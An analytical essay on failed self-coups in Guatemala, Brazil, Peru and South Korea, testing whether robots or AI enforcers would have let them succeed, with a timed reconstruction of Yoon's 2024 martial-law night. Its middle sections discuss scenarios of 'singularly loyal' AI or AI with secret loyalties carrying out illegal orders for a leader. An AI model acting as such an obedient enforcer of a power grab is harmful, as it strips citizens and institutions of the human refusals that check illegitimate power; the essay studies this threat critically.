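# Would automated enforcement have let failed self-coups succeed? South Korea, Brazil, Peru and Guatemala

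## What a self-coup is and what it needs people to do

A self-coup is an illegal attempt by a sitting leader to take powers that belong to other institutions, or to stay in office after their term ends. The Spanish word for it, autogolpe, is also common in English. In a well-known modern case, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed congress in April 1992 while army tanks ringed the building and kept lawmakers out. He ruled for another eight years.

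Elected presidents in Guatemala (1993), Brazil and Peru (both 2022) and South Korea (2024) tried or planned self-coups and failed. In each country soldiers, police or their commanders refused, delayed or withdrew. Whether drones, robots or AI-run systems could have replaced them depends a good deal on what they were needed to do.

### Self-coups, military coups and legal erosion

Powell and Thyne, two political scientists who maintain a list of coups since 1950, define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to unseat the executive. In a self-coup, the leader is the perpetrator and the target is usually a legislature, a court or an election result.

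An army can bring down a government by itself, but Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022) point out in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* that a president usually cannot close a congress alone. Presidents may not directly control any armed force, and because an order to close congress is unconstitutional, courts will not enforce it and legislators have no reason to obey it. The likely accomplices are the armed forces, other security forces, party allies, friendly judges and civilian supporters. Pion-Berlin and colleagues think the armed forces matter most.

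Self-coups also differ from what the political scientist Nancy Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement, in which a leader weakens the checks on the office step by step and mostly by legal means. For example, a loyal majority passes a law, or a referendum produces a new constitution. The result may be much the same, but no one has to block the entrance to a building. In 2017, Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, got around term limits with the approval of the courts. John Chin and Joe Wright, in Asia Times (2024), do not count this as a self-coup because the procedure was constitutional.

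It is often unclear whether an event counts as a self-coup. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) combined eight existing datasets with new research and identified 147 self-coups by elected and unelected leaders between 1950 and 2022, plus another 90 incidents that met only some of the criteria. With that many borderline cases, any success rate depends heavily on how the researcher defines a self-coup.

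### How often self-coups succeed

Chin and Wright, who helped create Colpus, a dataset of coups since the Second World War, spent three years on a companion dataset of self-coups. A case counts only if soldiers or civilians take a concrete, observable and illegal action that serves the leader's bid to keep or expand power. Posting troops at the doors of parliament qualifies, as does pressing officials to overturn a lost election, which is why the dataset includes Donald Trump's conduct after the 2020 US election. By December 2024 they had recorded 46 attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, a third of them in the previous decade.

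Chin and Wright report that more than four out of five self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders succeed. Early in their article they put the rate at around 80% of self-coups without that qualification, but the figure covers only the 46 attempts by elected leaders, not self-coups by dictators. It implies at least 37 successes and at most nine failures, including the attempts in Peru in 2022 and in South Korea. Ordinary coups succeed only about half the time.

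Only a quarter of the 46 attempts involved an emergency declaration. Attacks on opposition parties and interference in elections were much more common, and a leader can do a fair amount of both without sending troops, so the 80% figure does not measure how often soldiers obey.

Pion-Berlin and colleagues found a very different success rate. They recoded a University of Illinois list of 943 coups of all kinds and found 31 self-coups, nine of them in countries that were at least minimally democratic. Two of the seven in presidential democracies succeeded, as did both of those in parliamentary democracies. Their definition requires coercion or the threat of it, which probably explains some of the gap. The small sample probably contributes too, since reclassifying one case would change a rate based on nine by eleven percentage points. At least one of the nine is debatable. In 2020 Nayib Bukele,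 the president of El Salvador, entered the legislature with about 50 armed soldiers and police to demand approval of a loan, then backed down when the Supreme Court ruled against him. Pion-Berlin and colleagues class this as a failure "on balance".

The larger count better shows how power grabs by elected leaders usually end, but the cases in the smaller count are more like the attempts in Guatemala, Brazil, Peru and South Korea, which all took place in presidential systems and relied on a decree that somebody would have had to enforce.

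Scholars also disagree about why some self-coups fail. Pion-Berlin and colleagues hold that military backing separates success from failure, and Bukele's is the only failed attempt in their set that had it. But the order of events sometimes casts doubt on this view. In Ecuador in 2005, the army dropped President Lucio Gutiérrez after congress had voted to depose him and he had refused to go, so losing the army may not have caused his defeat. Chin and Wright argue more broadly that most failures occur when military and party elites both defect, and that open military support helps but is not always decisive.

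### Four attempts that failed

On 25 May 1993 President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala suspended parts of the constitution and announced the dissolution of Congress and the Supreme Court. He faced a corruption investigation and feared impeachment. The army enforced his decree at first and then withdrew its support, and he was out of office after about a week. (Powell and Thyne count an ordinary coup as successful if the perpetrators hold power for seven days, so by that yardstick Serrano came close.)

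Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential run-off in October 2022. According to a federal police report summarized in *How Jair Bolsonaro plotted to steal Brazil's 2022 election* (De Bruin and Sullivan, 2025), he met the heads of the armed forces and presented them with a draft decree meant to give a legal basis for overturning the result. The commanders of the army and the air force refused to take part, and the winner, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, took office on 1 January 2023.

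In Peru, President Pedro Castillo announced on 7 December 2022 that he was dissolving Congress, imposing a curfew and forming an emergency government. Congress was about to vote on his removal. Neither the armed forces nor the police acted on the announcement. By the end of the day, Congress had removed him, police had arrested him, and Vice President Dina Boluarte had taken his place.

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent special forces to the National Assembly. About 190 lawmakers got inside anyway and voted unanimously to repeal it, and Yoon lifted martial law about six hours after declaring it. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court upheld the impeachment on 4 April 2025.

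Brazil differs from the other cases because its decree never got past a draft. The Cline Center, which keeps the University of Illinois list, puts plots in a separate category, "conspiracy", alongside realized and unrealized coups. The Brazilian case still helps show what depended on people's willingness, because it shows how early they can refuse.

### The tasks

According to Grewal (2024), in *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, militaries help with self-coups by shutting down parliaments, repressing protests and prosecuting opponents in military courts. We can break down the South Korean attempt in more detail, because Yoon's forces deployed and investigators have since reconstructed much of what they were ordered to do. Here, an enforcement task is a concrete act that the attempt requires. There are five kinds: securing the legislature and the courts, finding and detaining opponents,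 controlling crowds, controlling communications, and handling the approvals and staff work needed for the other four.

Securing a legislature means preventing its members from meeting, or at least from voting. In Lima in 1992, tanks around the building were enough. In Seoul, the troops had orders to block the vote on lifting martial law, and the Speaker had to climb a wall to get in. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* reports that Yoon gave those orders himself. Courts and election authorities can also be targets. Yoon's forces took control of the National Election Commission's buildings, according to a 2025 study by Ro, Croissant and Kuehn for the German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA). A closed legislature also has to be kept closed, which takes guards for weeks or months.

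Detaining opponents requires people to find them and people to seize and hold them. In South Korea this work fell to military intelligence units, whose targets included election officials, prominent opposition legislators, and leaders of both Yoon's own party and the main opposition party.

A self-coup also has to contend with crowds. Yoon's martial law decree banned rallies and demonstrations along with all other political activity, but civilians came to the Assembly anyway and physically confronted the soldiers, which helped keep them out of the main hall. Crowds can also make soldiers unwilling to clear a street even when they are able to. Chin and Wright note that members of the military can get nervous and defect when masses of people pour into the streets.

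Controlling communications means controlling both what the media publish and what people can send to one another. The decree, quoted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*, placed all media under the Martial Law Command. The sites that the forces were to seize included the office of an online outlet close to the opposition. Meanwhile, Lee Jae-myung, the opposition leader, livestreamed his rush to parliament and asked citizens to come and defend it. The failure to control communications made two other tasks harder, because the people who answered his call became the crowd that stood between the soldiers and the lawmakers.

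The approvals and staff work are the least visible part of a self-coup. Someone drafts the decree, ministers and commanders agree to it, and staff officers turn the president's wish into orders that name units, places and times. Yoon's circle had worked on this for months. GIGA dates the first plans to March 2024 or earlier and describes secret meetings between the defence minister and unit commanders, some with Yoon present. A retired general reportedly recruited serving officers through personal ties and his influence over promotions. Bolsonaro's plan stopped at this stage, when two commanders would not agree.

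### The people between the order and the act

Each task depends on a chain of people, and a human link is anyone in that chain whose cooperation is needed to carry out the leader's order. When Yoon wanted the Assembly vote blocked, the links included the head of the Special Warfare Command, the officers who led the units to the building, and the soldiers at the entrance. A president can skip a link by phoning someone further down the chain, but someone still has to physically block the entrance.

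People in such a position can fail the leader by refusing or by complying slowly. Refusal means openly declining an order, either in advance, as the Brazilian army and air force commanders did, or on the spot. Slow compliance means appearing to obey while delaying, asking for clarification or withholding force. Some South Korean soldiers did this when they deliberately stalled operations on the night of 3 December.

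Refusal usually leaves witnesses and often a record, but deliberately slow compliance is harder to establish because a unit can also be late for reasons unrelated to conscience. GIGA reports that a delay in mobilising the military gave lawmakers time to enter the Assembly, and separately that some personnel stalled on purpose. How much of the delay came from the stalling is unclear. The same study finds that significant parts of the deployed units complied, and attributes the coup's failure to the swift resistance of opposition parties and civil society. OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025) puts more weight on the military, listing its reluctance to use force among the reasons Yoon failed.

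One should not expect a professional army to refuse, either. Grewal argues that armies with a history of meddling in politics refuse a president more easily, as in Guatemala and Brazil, while apolitical armies tend to follow the commander-in-chief, partly because refusing would itself feel like meddling. Tunisia's army had long stayed out of politics, and in July 2021 it shut the parliament when President Kais Saied told it to. A Tunisian general told Grewal that calling the order unconstitutional would have been an intervention in politics, and asked, "Would that have been better for the country?"

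## The argument that machines would have changed the outcome, and how to test it

Some of the soldiers in Seoul stalled, and two Brazilian commanders said no. Machines would presumably have done neither, so it is tempting to conclude that a leader with enough drones and robots would have succeeded. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The attempt failed because people refused, delayed or withdrew.
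2. Machines could have done what those people would not do.
3. The machines would have obeyed the leader.
4. Nothing else would have stopped the attempt.

The argument needs all of them, and confidence drops quickly when four uncertain claims have to hold together. If each premise is 80% likely given the ones before it, all four hold only 41% of the time. (The 80% is purely for illustration. Some of the premises are much more plausible than others, and the answer varies by country.)

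Automated enforcement here means enforcement by machines or software, with few or no people involved in carrying it out. A remote-controlled drone still has an operator, who can refuse an order. An autonomous machine does not need an operator for each act, though someone still has to buy, program and deploy it.

### Where the argument comes from

The worry predates today's AI. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report on fully autonomous weapons. Announcing it, Human Rights Watch (2012) warned that such weapons would weaken non-legal checks on killing civilians. It said that a robot could not feel compassion for its victims and that an autocrat could turn robots on the country's own people. A campaign for a preemptive ban began in April 2013. By that November, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 states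 had agreed to hold a meeting of experts on the subject.

That version of the argument is about killing, but much of the work of a self-coup is less violent, such as guarding a door, making an arrest or getting a minister's signature. A soldier who would never fire on a crowd might still turn lawmakers away from parliament. A machine's lack of compassion therefore helps a leader most when the task is violent.

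Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the fullest recent version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, and they apply it to clerks and officials as well as soldiers. They point out that even dictators rely on other people to fight, administer and work. AI that could replace those people would remove the dependence, because its makers could build it to be "singularly loyal", meaning obedient to one person or a small group. Davidson and colleagues regard human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders as a crucial check on power throughout history, and they expect that a head of state who no longer faced that reluctance could stage a coup much more easily.

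One of their scenarios shows how this might happen without anyone planning a coup. As tensions with a rival power rise, military officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers are under great pressure to deploy them quickly. They train the system to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority, so in some circumstances it will carry out illegal orders.

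Davidson and colleagues also worry about AI with secret loyalties and about powerful AI that only a few people can use. A sitting president has less need for secrecy. Davidson says in an AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that a president could openly ask for loyal machines and claim a legitimate reason.

The argument, as Davidson and colleagues present it, assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, public administration and persuasion, along with robots that can fully replace human soldiers. In April 2025 they judged existing AI too limited to help significantly with a coup, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. AI software has improved a great deal since then, but the scenario also requires robots that can do a soldier's physical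 work and an army that has bought and deployed them.

The army would not have to be fully automated. Davidson and colleagues cite past coups in which very small forces were enough: 150 soldiers in Gabon in the 1960s, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and only 10 in Ghana in 1981. But if so few soldiers can be enough, a leader who can recruit them has little need for robots. Such small forces succeed only when the rest of the army does not intervene.

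Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made a similar argument. Business Today (2026) reports his warning that a single leader could in theory control 10 million autonomous drones, whereas soldiers can question or refuse an unlawful command. The Decoder notes that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it has no bearing on whether soldiers' refusals decided the outcome in Seoul or Lima.

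### Replies to the argument

If the success rate Chin and Wright report is right, most self-coups by elected leaders succeed with ordinary human help, so either people usually comply or the leader does not need many people to. Automation could have changed the outcome only of the self-coups that failed, and even in those, the leader may have been defeated by something other than people's refusal to comply, as the GIGA study's account of South Korea suggests.

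Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, asked why other people would not use powerful AI to stop the leader. Davidson answered that the government controls the robots, so opponents with equally good AI could not simply install it on the robots. Filan then imagined an admiral persuading robot soldiers to change sides. Davidson thought the people who buy the robots and set up their software would be better placed than an admiral to do that.

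I think the exchange concedes more than it may seem to.

Automation moves some of the human decisions to an earlier date instead of removing them. An engineer or a procurement officer decides whether to cooperate a year or two before the attempt, instead of a soldier at the door deciding on the night. That person may not know what the machine will eventually do, and so has less reason to refuse.

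Davidson also calls the one-for-one replacement of soldiers by robots "just a simplification". A real automated military would have hundreds of AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment, and Davidson doubts that a company could secretly put all of it under a small group's control. A president acting openly would find this easier, but would still have to make a complicated collection of machines work together.

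Davidson and colleagues do not expect obedience by default either. They predict pressure to make military AI follow the law, and some developers want their systems to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, compares such a refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

The fourth premise requires the most capable technology. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that handed power back because discontent was so widespread and the country could not function well without other people's cooperation. Davidson suggests that sufficiently powerful AI might replace those people too. Running the ports, hospitals and tax offices of a country whose workers have walked out would take far more automation than holding a parliament building. Without AI that can do that work,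 the leader has to win before the wider society mobilises, which depends partly on whom soldiers and officials expect to win.

### Testing a what-if

Nobody can rerun the night of 3 December 2024 with different soldiers. When scholars cannot repeat an event, they often test a proposed cause by imagining the same case without it, a practice Fearon (1991) examines in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*. Richard Ned Lebow argues in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000) that such reasoning differs from ordinary factual argument only in degree, since both depend on good assumptions, sound logic and consistency with the evidence. Anyone who says that Yoon failed because soldiers stalled implies that he would have got further if they had not.

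People can easily invent a counterfactual that suits them. The political scientist Jack Levy observes that political leaders defend their policies by describing the disasters they say the alternatives would have caused. In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, Tetlock and Belkin (1996) tried to set standards for telling plausible counterfactuals from implausible ones.

One such standard is the minimal-change rule, under which we change one thing and keep everything else that could still have been true. For Seoul, this means imagining that Yoon's forces had some machines, while keeping the lawmakers who got inside, the livestream and the crowd. We could not also make Yoon more popular.

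The changed condition must also be compatible with the rest of the story, a requirement scholars call cotenability. This is hard to satisfy with robot armies. If South Korea's president had commanded thousands of loyal robots, the country would probably have argued about them for years beforehand. The Assembly might have restricted their use, and opposition leaders might have prepared for a president to turn the robots on them. It would then make little sense to assume that the rest of the night would have gone as it did.

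Guatemala in 1993 could not have had the drones of 2026. A strict minimal-change rule would therefore exclude the question of whether they would have changed the outcome, though Lebow finds many of the proposed criteria for counterfactuals unrealistic and too restrictive. The question still seems worth asking if we treat it as a way to find out how much the army's cooperation mattered, and not as a history that could have happened.

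The argument about machines holds only if refusal was necessary for the failure, meaning that the attempt would have succeeded without it. Showing that refusal was sufficient, meaning that it would have stopped the attempt whatever else happened, is not enough. Suppose the stalling soldiers and the crowd outside the Assembly would each, on their own, have caused enough delay for the vote to take place. Then both were sufficient and neither was necessary, and the attempt would have failed even without the stalling.

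It is hard to show that a refusal was necessary for a whole attempt to fail, so it helps to look at one stage at a time. A refusal or delay is pivotal if the attempt would probably have got past that stage without it. A leader can get past a stage and still be far from success, since using troops to clear a chamber at midnight does not settle who will govern a month later.

### Three levels of automation

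The second premise is much easier to believe about some machines than others, so it helps to fix what the leader has.

| Level | Equipment | Whose cooperation the leader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the government had in service at the time | Most of the original chain |
| 2 | What is in service anywhere by the end of 2026, bought in quantity | Fewer people on the spot, but still commanders, operators and technicians |
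| 3 | A hypothetical force that can do every enforcement task | Nobody below the leader |

Level 1 changes the least. The leader has the same equipment and uses it in place of unwilling people wherever it can do the job. Level 2 adds a large purchase and, in Guatemala's case, technology from 33 years later.

Level 3 is close to what Davidson and colleagues assume. At this level we take the second premise as true, so we can test the first and the fourth. If an attempt would have failed even with a Level 3 force that obeyed every order, the unwillingness of soldiers and police was not necessary for its failure. If the attempt would have succeeded, we learn that enforcement mattered, but very little about what a president could do with existing machines.

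### How much does removing people help?

A leader who needs fewer people to comply may be more likely to get his way. Suppose he needs ten people, and each complies with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all ten comply is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If machines reduce the number he needs to three, the chance rises to about 73%.

But people in a chain of command do not decide independently. If all ten instead did whatever one commander did, and the commander complied with probability 0.9, the chance that everyone complied would be 90%. It would stay at 90% if the chain shrank to that commander and two others, so removing the subordinates would not help the leader.

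Real chains probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose the commander complies with probability 0.9 and, if so, each of nine subordinates complies with probability 0.99. The order then gets through 82% of the time. Replacing seven of the subordinates with machines that always comply raises that by six percentage points, to 88%. Most of the remaining risk of failure comes from the commander's one-in-ten chance of refusing, which the machines don't change.

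Chin and Wright's success rate provides a rough check on the independent version. If every self-coup needed ten people to comply independently, and nothing else could stop it, an 80% success rate would require each person to comply about 98% of the time. The comparison is loose because many self-coups need far less enforcement than that, but it suggests that a long chain of people is not much of an obstacle when most of them expect to go along.

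The calculation also assumes that every person is indispensable. That may be true of a minister who must sign the decree, but it is rarely true of one soldier among many at a door. If any eight of the ten are enough, and each again complies independently with probability 0.9, the leader gets at least eight 93% of the time without machines. Automation helps the leader most when it replaces people who are indispensable, decide independently, and are reasonably likely to refuse.

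## South Korea, 2024: orders carried out slowly, partly or not at all

Generals, police chiefs and junior officers have described the night of 3 December 2024 to parliament, to prosecutors or in court. Most had reason to sound reluctant to follow orders, because that might shorten a prison sentence. The times of events are harder to embellish, and they show that one of the most praised refusals came after the vote it was credited with protecting.

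### The night by the clock

Under South Korea's constitution, a president must lift martial law if a majority of all 300 members of parliament demands it. Yoon's forces therefore had to keep 151 lawmakers from meeting and voting.

The times below come from three accounts. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) focuses on the officers and officials who resisted. Reuters (2024) interviewed more than a dozen officials, lawmakers and staffers right after the event. *조성현 대령의 그날, ‘공’과 ‘과’ 무엇이 앞서는가* (2026), from the Korean news weekly Hankyoreh 21, draws on interrogation records and court testimony.

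| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21:00 | Yoon convenes his cabinet | Reuters |
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law | Won |
| 22:46 | A colonel refuses the special forces' helicopters entry to Seoul's airspace, the first of three refusals | Won |
| 22:50 | Police are blocking access to the Assembly | Reuters |
| 23:40 | Helicopters start landing soldiers in the Assembly grounds | Reuters |
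| 00:32–00:36 | Yoon phones the head of the Capital Defense Command three times about carrying lawmakers out | Hankyoreh 21 |
| 00:42 | That commander orders Colonel Cho Sung-hyun to drag lawmakers out | Hankyoreh 21 |
| 01:02 | Lawmakers vote 190–0 to demand an end to martial law | Won |
| 01:04 | Another 50 of Cho's soldiers reach Seogang Bridge | Hankyoreh 21 |
| 01:10 | Troops start leaving the Assembly building | Reuters |
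| 01:20 | Cho tells the soldiers at the bridge to wait | Hankyoreh 21 |
| 04:30 | Yoon says he will lift martial law | Reuters |

Yoon's own ministers were the first to object. Three government officials told Reuters that most of the cabinet opposed the plan, and one of them named the prime minister and the foreign and finance ministers among the opponents. Yoon went ahead anyway, so whatever the ministers' formal role, in practice he did not need their approval.

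### The airspace and the gates

Flights over Seoul needed clearance from Colonel Kim Moon-sang of the Capital Defense Command. When the special forces requested clearance for their helicopters, nobody told Kim clearly what the flights were for, so he refused three times. Won estimates that this delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes.

Won gives a procedural reason for Kim's decision. An officer can refuse an unexplained flight without having any opinion about martial law. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* calls the decision justified disobedience, but traces it to poor communication with the officer controlling the airspace. The delay therefore came partly from a refusal and partly from bad preparation.

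The police were much faster, and were at the gates 23 minutes after the declaration. An opposition staffer told Reuters that they stood at every door of the main hall. But they were unsure whether to let lawmakers in. Lee Jun-seok, an opposition lawmaker, overheard police on their radios telling one another at some times to let lawmakers in and at other times to keep them out. Several senior members of the main opposition party climbed the walls to get in.

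The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, later testified that Yoon phoned him six times between 23:15 and 00:14. In his account, reported in Financial News' *Jo Jiho* (2025), Yoon first told him to control the Assembly, and he answered that he had no legal grounds. As more lawmakers climbed over the wall, Yoon told him to arrest them all. Cho said he had already decided not to make the arrests when he spoke to the interior minister at 23:36, and that he did not mention the order to the minister. But he had sent police to the Assembly gates, and in February 2026 a court sentenced him to 12 years in prison.

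The police cordon did not stop everyone, but it had some effect. Of the 110 members who missed the vote, most were reportedly unable to get past police or soldiers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kukhim, Including Choo Kyung-ho and 91 Others, Abstain from Vote*. Others were away in their constituencies, and a change of venue for a ruling-party meeting caused confusion. Another 40 absences would have left the Assembly one member short of a majority.

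### Inside the building

Reuters counted 230 soldiers who arrived on 24 helicopter flights and another 50 who came over a fence. They broke windows to get into the main building. Staffers and citizens piled chairs, tables and flower pots against the doors, and some staffers used fire extinguishers to keep the soldiers back.

Park You-soo, an Assembly security officer, grabbed two of the soldiers coming in and held on until they all fell to the floor. In a 2026 interview, *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops*, Park, who had little reason to flatter the soldiers, described them as highly trained but clearly holding back. In his view, they were armed and could easily have overpowered the staff, but they only pushed forward.

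The order to remove lawmakers came about an hour after the first landing. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who headed the Special Warfare Command, told parliament that Yoon called him between about 00:30 and 00:40. According to his account in Asia Business Daily, Yoon said the Assembly did not seem to have a quorum yet and ordered him to break down the door and drag out the people inside. Kwak asked his field commanders whether they should fire warning shots or cut the electricity, and they said no. Colonel Kim Hyun-tae, whose 707th Special Mission Group was at the building, said he had warned Kwak that pushing further would be dangerous.

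Kwak testified that he then stopped the operation without telling Yoon. He said he did so because his soldiers would later become lawbreakers and breaking in by force would injure too many people.

Brigadier General Lee Sang-hyun, who led the 1st Airborne Brigade under Kwak, gave a different account. He testified that Kwak phoned him between 00:50 and 01:00 and passed on the president's order to break down the door, cutting the electricity if necessary. According to a separate Asia Business Daily report, Lee repeated the order to a battalion commander, became uneasy about its politics, and told his men to leave the building.

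Both accounts may be true if Kwak passed the order down before dropping it. In that case, he changed his mind only a few minutes before the vote, or possibly after it. The order would also have gone at least two ranks further down than his testimony suggests, and the brigade commander's change of mind would have mattered as much as Kwak's.

Yun Jun-ho's *법원, '계엄 가담' 김현태 징역 12년 선고* (2026) reports that judges sentenced Kim Hyun-tae to 12 years in prison and Lee Sang-hyun to 10 in August 2026. Kwak received nine years in September, the shortest term among five former commanders sentenced that day, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). These sentences don't rule out that an officer balked at one order, since he could still have taken part in the insurrection for most of the night.

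Lieutenant General Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defense Command, faced a more practical problem. The Korea Times' *Yoon gave specific orders for martial law arrests, says army commander* reports that he told prosecutors Yoon wanted soldiers to go in and carry the lawmakers out, four soldiers to each lawmaker. Lee answered "Yes", then asked his subordinates whether they could do it. They replied that even getting in was hard. He had sent more than 200 people, of whom about 40 reached the grounds and none entered the main building. The subordinates' answer may have partly reflected unwillingness, but a crowd and a barricade were also in their way.

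The troops' restraint also had several causes. According to The Diplomat, a commander in the 1st Airborne Brigade kept the live ammunition himself and told his troops to avoid contact with civilians. Lee Jin-woo said he had told his soldiers to go unarmed and that the martial law commander, General Park An-su, had approved. Soldiers who didn't fire because their superiors had withheld ammunition were obeying orders, but others held back by their own choice. Won describes a lieutenant colonel, Kim Hyung-ki, who received orders to drag out lawmakers and disperse citizens and responded passively. He later testified that soldiers owe obedience only when their mission is to defend the nation and its people.

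### The election commission, the arrest list and the media

Outside the Assembly, military lawyers were the first to resist. Lieutenant General Yeo In-hyung, head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command, ordered troops to seize the National Election Commission's servers. His legal director, Colonel Yoon Bi-na, and all six other members of her office objected. She argued that the search would violate the constitution and the martial law statute, and that a lawful search has to specify the alleged crime. In the Army's 1st Corps, the legal director, Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, reported that an order to set up a joint situation room with the police was illegal. Other corps sent troops, and Won credits her with keeping the 1st Corps from doing so.

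The counterintelligence investigators went to the commission anyway. Lee Gi-heon, an opposition lawmaker, says that a superior beat a major who objected and forced him onto the bus. The soldiers reportedly stalled when they arrived, some by eating instant noodles at a convenience store, until the Assembly's vote gave them a reason to leave. They took no servers. The Korea Times' *Some officers, soldiers resisted martial law orders in their own ways* takes all this from a press release by Lee, who has a side in the matter. The soldiers also had to stall for only a couple of hours, and would have had to continue for much longer if the vote had failed.

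Yoon's arrest plans depended on help from other agencies. Won writes that the police chief received a list of prominent politicians, journalists and judges to locate, and did not cooperate. Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the National Intelligence Service, testified that Yoon phoned him and told him to help the military arrest the people on the list. Won writes that Hong did nothing because the order made no sense to him. But in August 2026 a second special counsel's team said that nobody should rely on Hong's word alone, according to Bang (2026), in *1차 내란특검 판단 뒤집은 2차 종합특검*. Yeo, whose command organised arrest teams, was sentenced to 18 years in prison, the heaviest sentence of the five commanders. The court found him guilty of trying to arrest politicians, including Lee Jae-myung, who is now president.

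Yoon's decree announced control of the media, but Reuters reported that nobody exerted it. Kwak told parliament that the defence minister had given him six places to secure: the Assembly, three election commission offices, the main opposition party's headquarters and a polling company called Kkot, or "Flower". The same minister reportedly gave the police chief a one-page schedule for sending troops to some of those places. The police chief's wife testified that she also saw the broadcaster MBC named on it, and that she advised him to tear it up.

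The reason the livestreams kept running is less well documented than the rest of the night. A livestream needs a phone and a mobile network, and Kwak's six sites included no broadcaster or telephone company, so lawmakers could have kept streaming even if his soldiers had taken all six. Most likely, Yoon's forces concentrated on buildings and nobody got round to the networks, though an unreported refusal to shut them down could have had the same effect.

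### The race to 151

By the time of the vote, 190 members were present, 39 more than they needed for a majority. No reliable count exists of how many were there at each earlier moment, but a few clues narrow the possible numbers.

Yoon's reported remark to Kwak is the best of them. If the Assembly really was short of a quorum at 00:30 to 00:40, then at most 150 members were there, and at least 40 arrived in the last half hour or so. Yoon may have been working from old information, and he may have meant the chamber and not the whole building. His remark does fit a very simple model, in which members arrived at a steady rate from the declaration at 22:27 to the vote at 01:02. That works out at a little over one a minute:

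| Time | Members present at a steady rate |
|---|---|
| 23:00 | about 40 |
| 23:40 | about 90 |
| 00:30 | about 151 |
| 01:02 | 190 |

The figures for the first hour are probably too high, because members had to hear the news and cross the city before they could climb the National Assembly's walls.

Without the airspace refusals, the first helicopter would have landed at about 23:00. The soldiers aboard would have found police already at the gates, perhaps a few dozen lawmakers, and a building that is usually deserted at that hour. Staff would have had little time to build barricades, and the crowd outside would have been smaller. There would also have been few soldiers at first, because the 24 flights carried 230 people, an average of fewer than ten each.

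Those 40 minutes may have mattered more than their length suggests, because the soldiers' task changed. Early on, they would have had to keep people out of a nearly empty building. By the time Yoon was demanding that they break down the door, they had to get past staff and citizens who were physically resisting and remove well over a hundred elected politicians. Kwak and his officers objected to this largely because people would get hurt, and they might not have objected to the earlier task.

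An earlier landing may well not have stopped the vote. The soldiers actually arrived 82 minutes before lawmakers voted, and did not stop them. A retired general cited by The Diplomat said that field commanders had received only broad instructions, such as "occupy the National Assembly", with no details about how much force to use. With such vague orders, the soldiers might have wasted an extra 40 minutes too. Lawmakers shut out of the chamber might also have tried to vote somewhere else, which would have led to a dispute over whether the vote counted.

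On balance, Kim Moon-sang's refusal is the best candidate for a single pivotal act. If the helicopters had landed by 23:00, Yoon's forces would have had perhaps an even chance of preventing a vote that night. That estimate rests on a guess about how soldiers would have behaved in an emptier building, and could reasonably be much higher or lower.

### Colonel Cho and the bridge

Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who led the 1st Security Group of the Capital Defense Command, made the best-known refusal of the night. In Won's account, Cho sensed that the order to remove lawmakers was wrong and told his troops not to cross Seogang Bridge, which leads to the island where the Assembly is. In September 2025 Cho received a medal for defending constitutional values. He declined a special promotion to brigadier general.

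However, the soldiers Cho stopped reached the bridge at 01:04, two minutes after the vote. Their leader told investigators that Cho phoned at about 01:20 and told them to wait. His order kept 50 more soldiers away from the Assembly while martial law was still formally in force, but it cannot have helped the vote to pass.

At 00:42, before the vote, Lee Jin-woo ordered Cho to drag lawmakers out. Fifteen of Cho's soldiers were just climbing into the grounds. Cho said he understood, but about a minute later he phoned back and asked Lee to reconsider, saying his unit could not do this alone and Lee should talk to the special forces commander. A few days later, he told prosecutors that he did not know the law but clearly felt he should not carry out the order. He also testified that he never passed it on to the 15 soldiers.

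This was slow compliance rather than refusal. Lee then changed the order to clearing a path through the people at the entrance if the special forces brought lawmakers out, and Cho testified that he did pass that one on.

Two special counsels disagreed about whether to prosecute the colonel. The first, Cho Eun-suk, decided not to, reasoning that the colonel had responded passively, finally refused, quickly undone the illegal situation he helped create, and contributed decisively to an early end to martial law. The second, Kwon Chang-yeong, indicted the colonel on 19 August 2026 for playing an important role in an insurrection. Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports that the colonel is accused of sending troops to the Assembly with batons and blank ammunition although he knew there was no terrorist threat, and of not promptly withdrawing them after the order to remove lawmakers.

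Cho says in his defence that he thought the deployment was an unannounced counter-terrorism drill, and that he deliberately held troops at the bridge to avoid carrying out the order. Lee did tell him at 22:05 to treat the call-up as a drill. But Cho told investigators that he had followed Yoon's address on his phone, and the second special counsel argues that anyone who did so could tell the motive was political.

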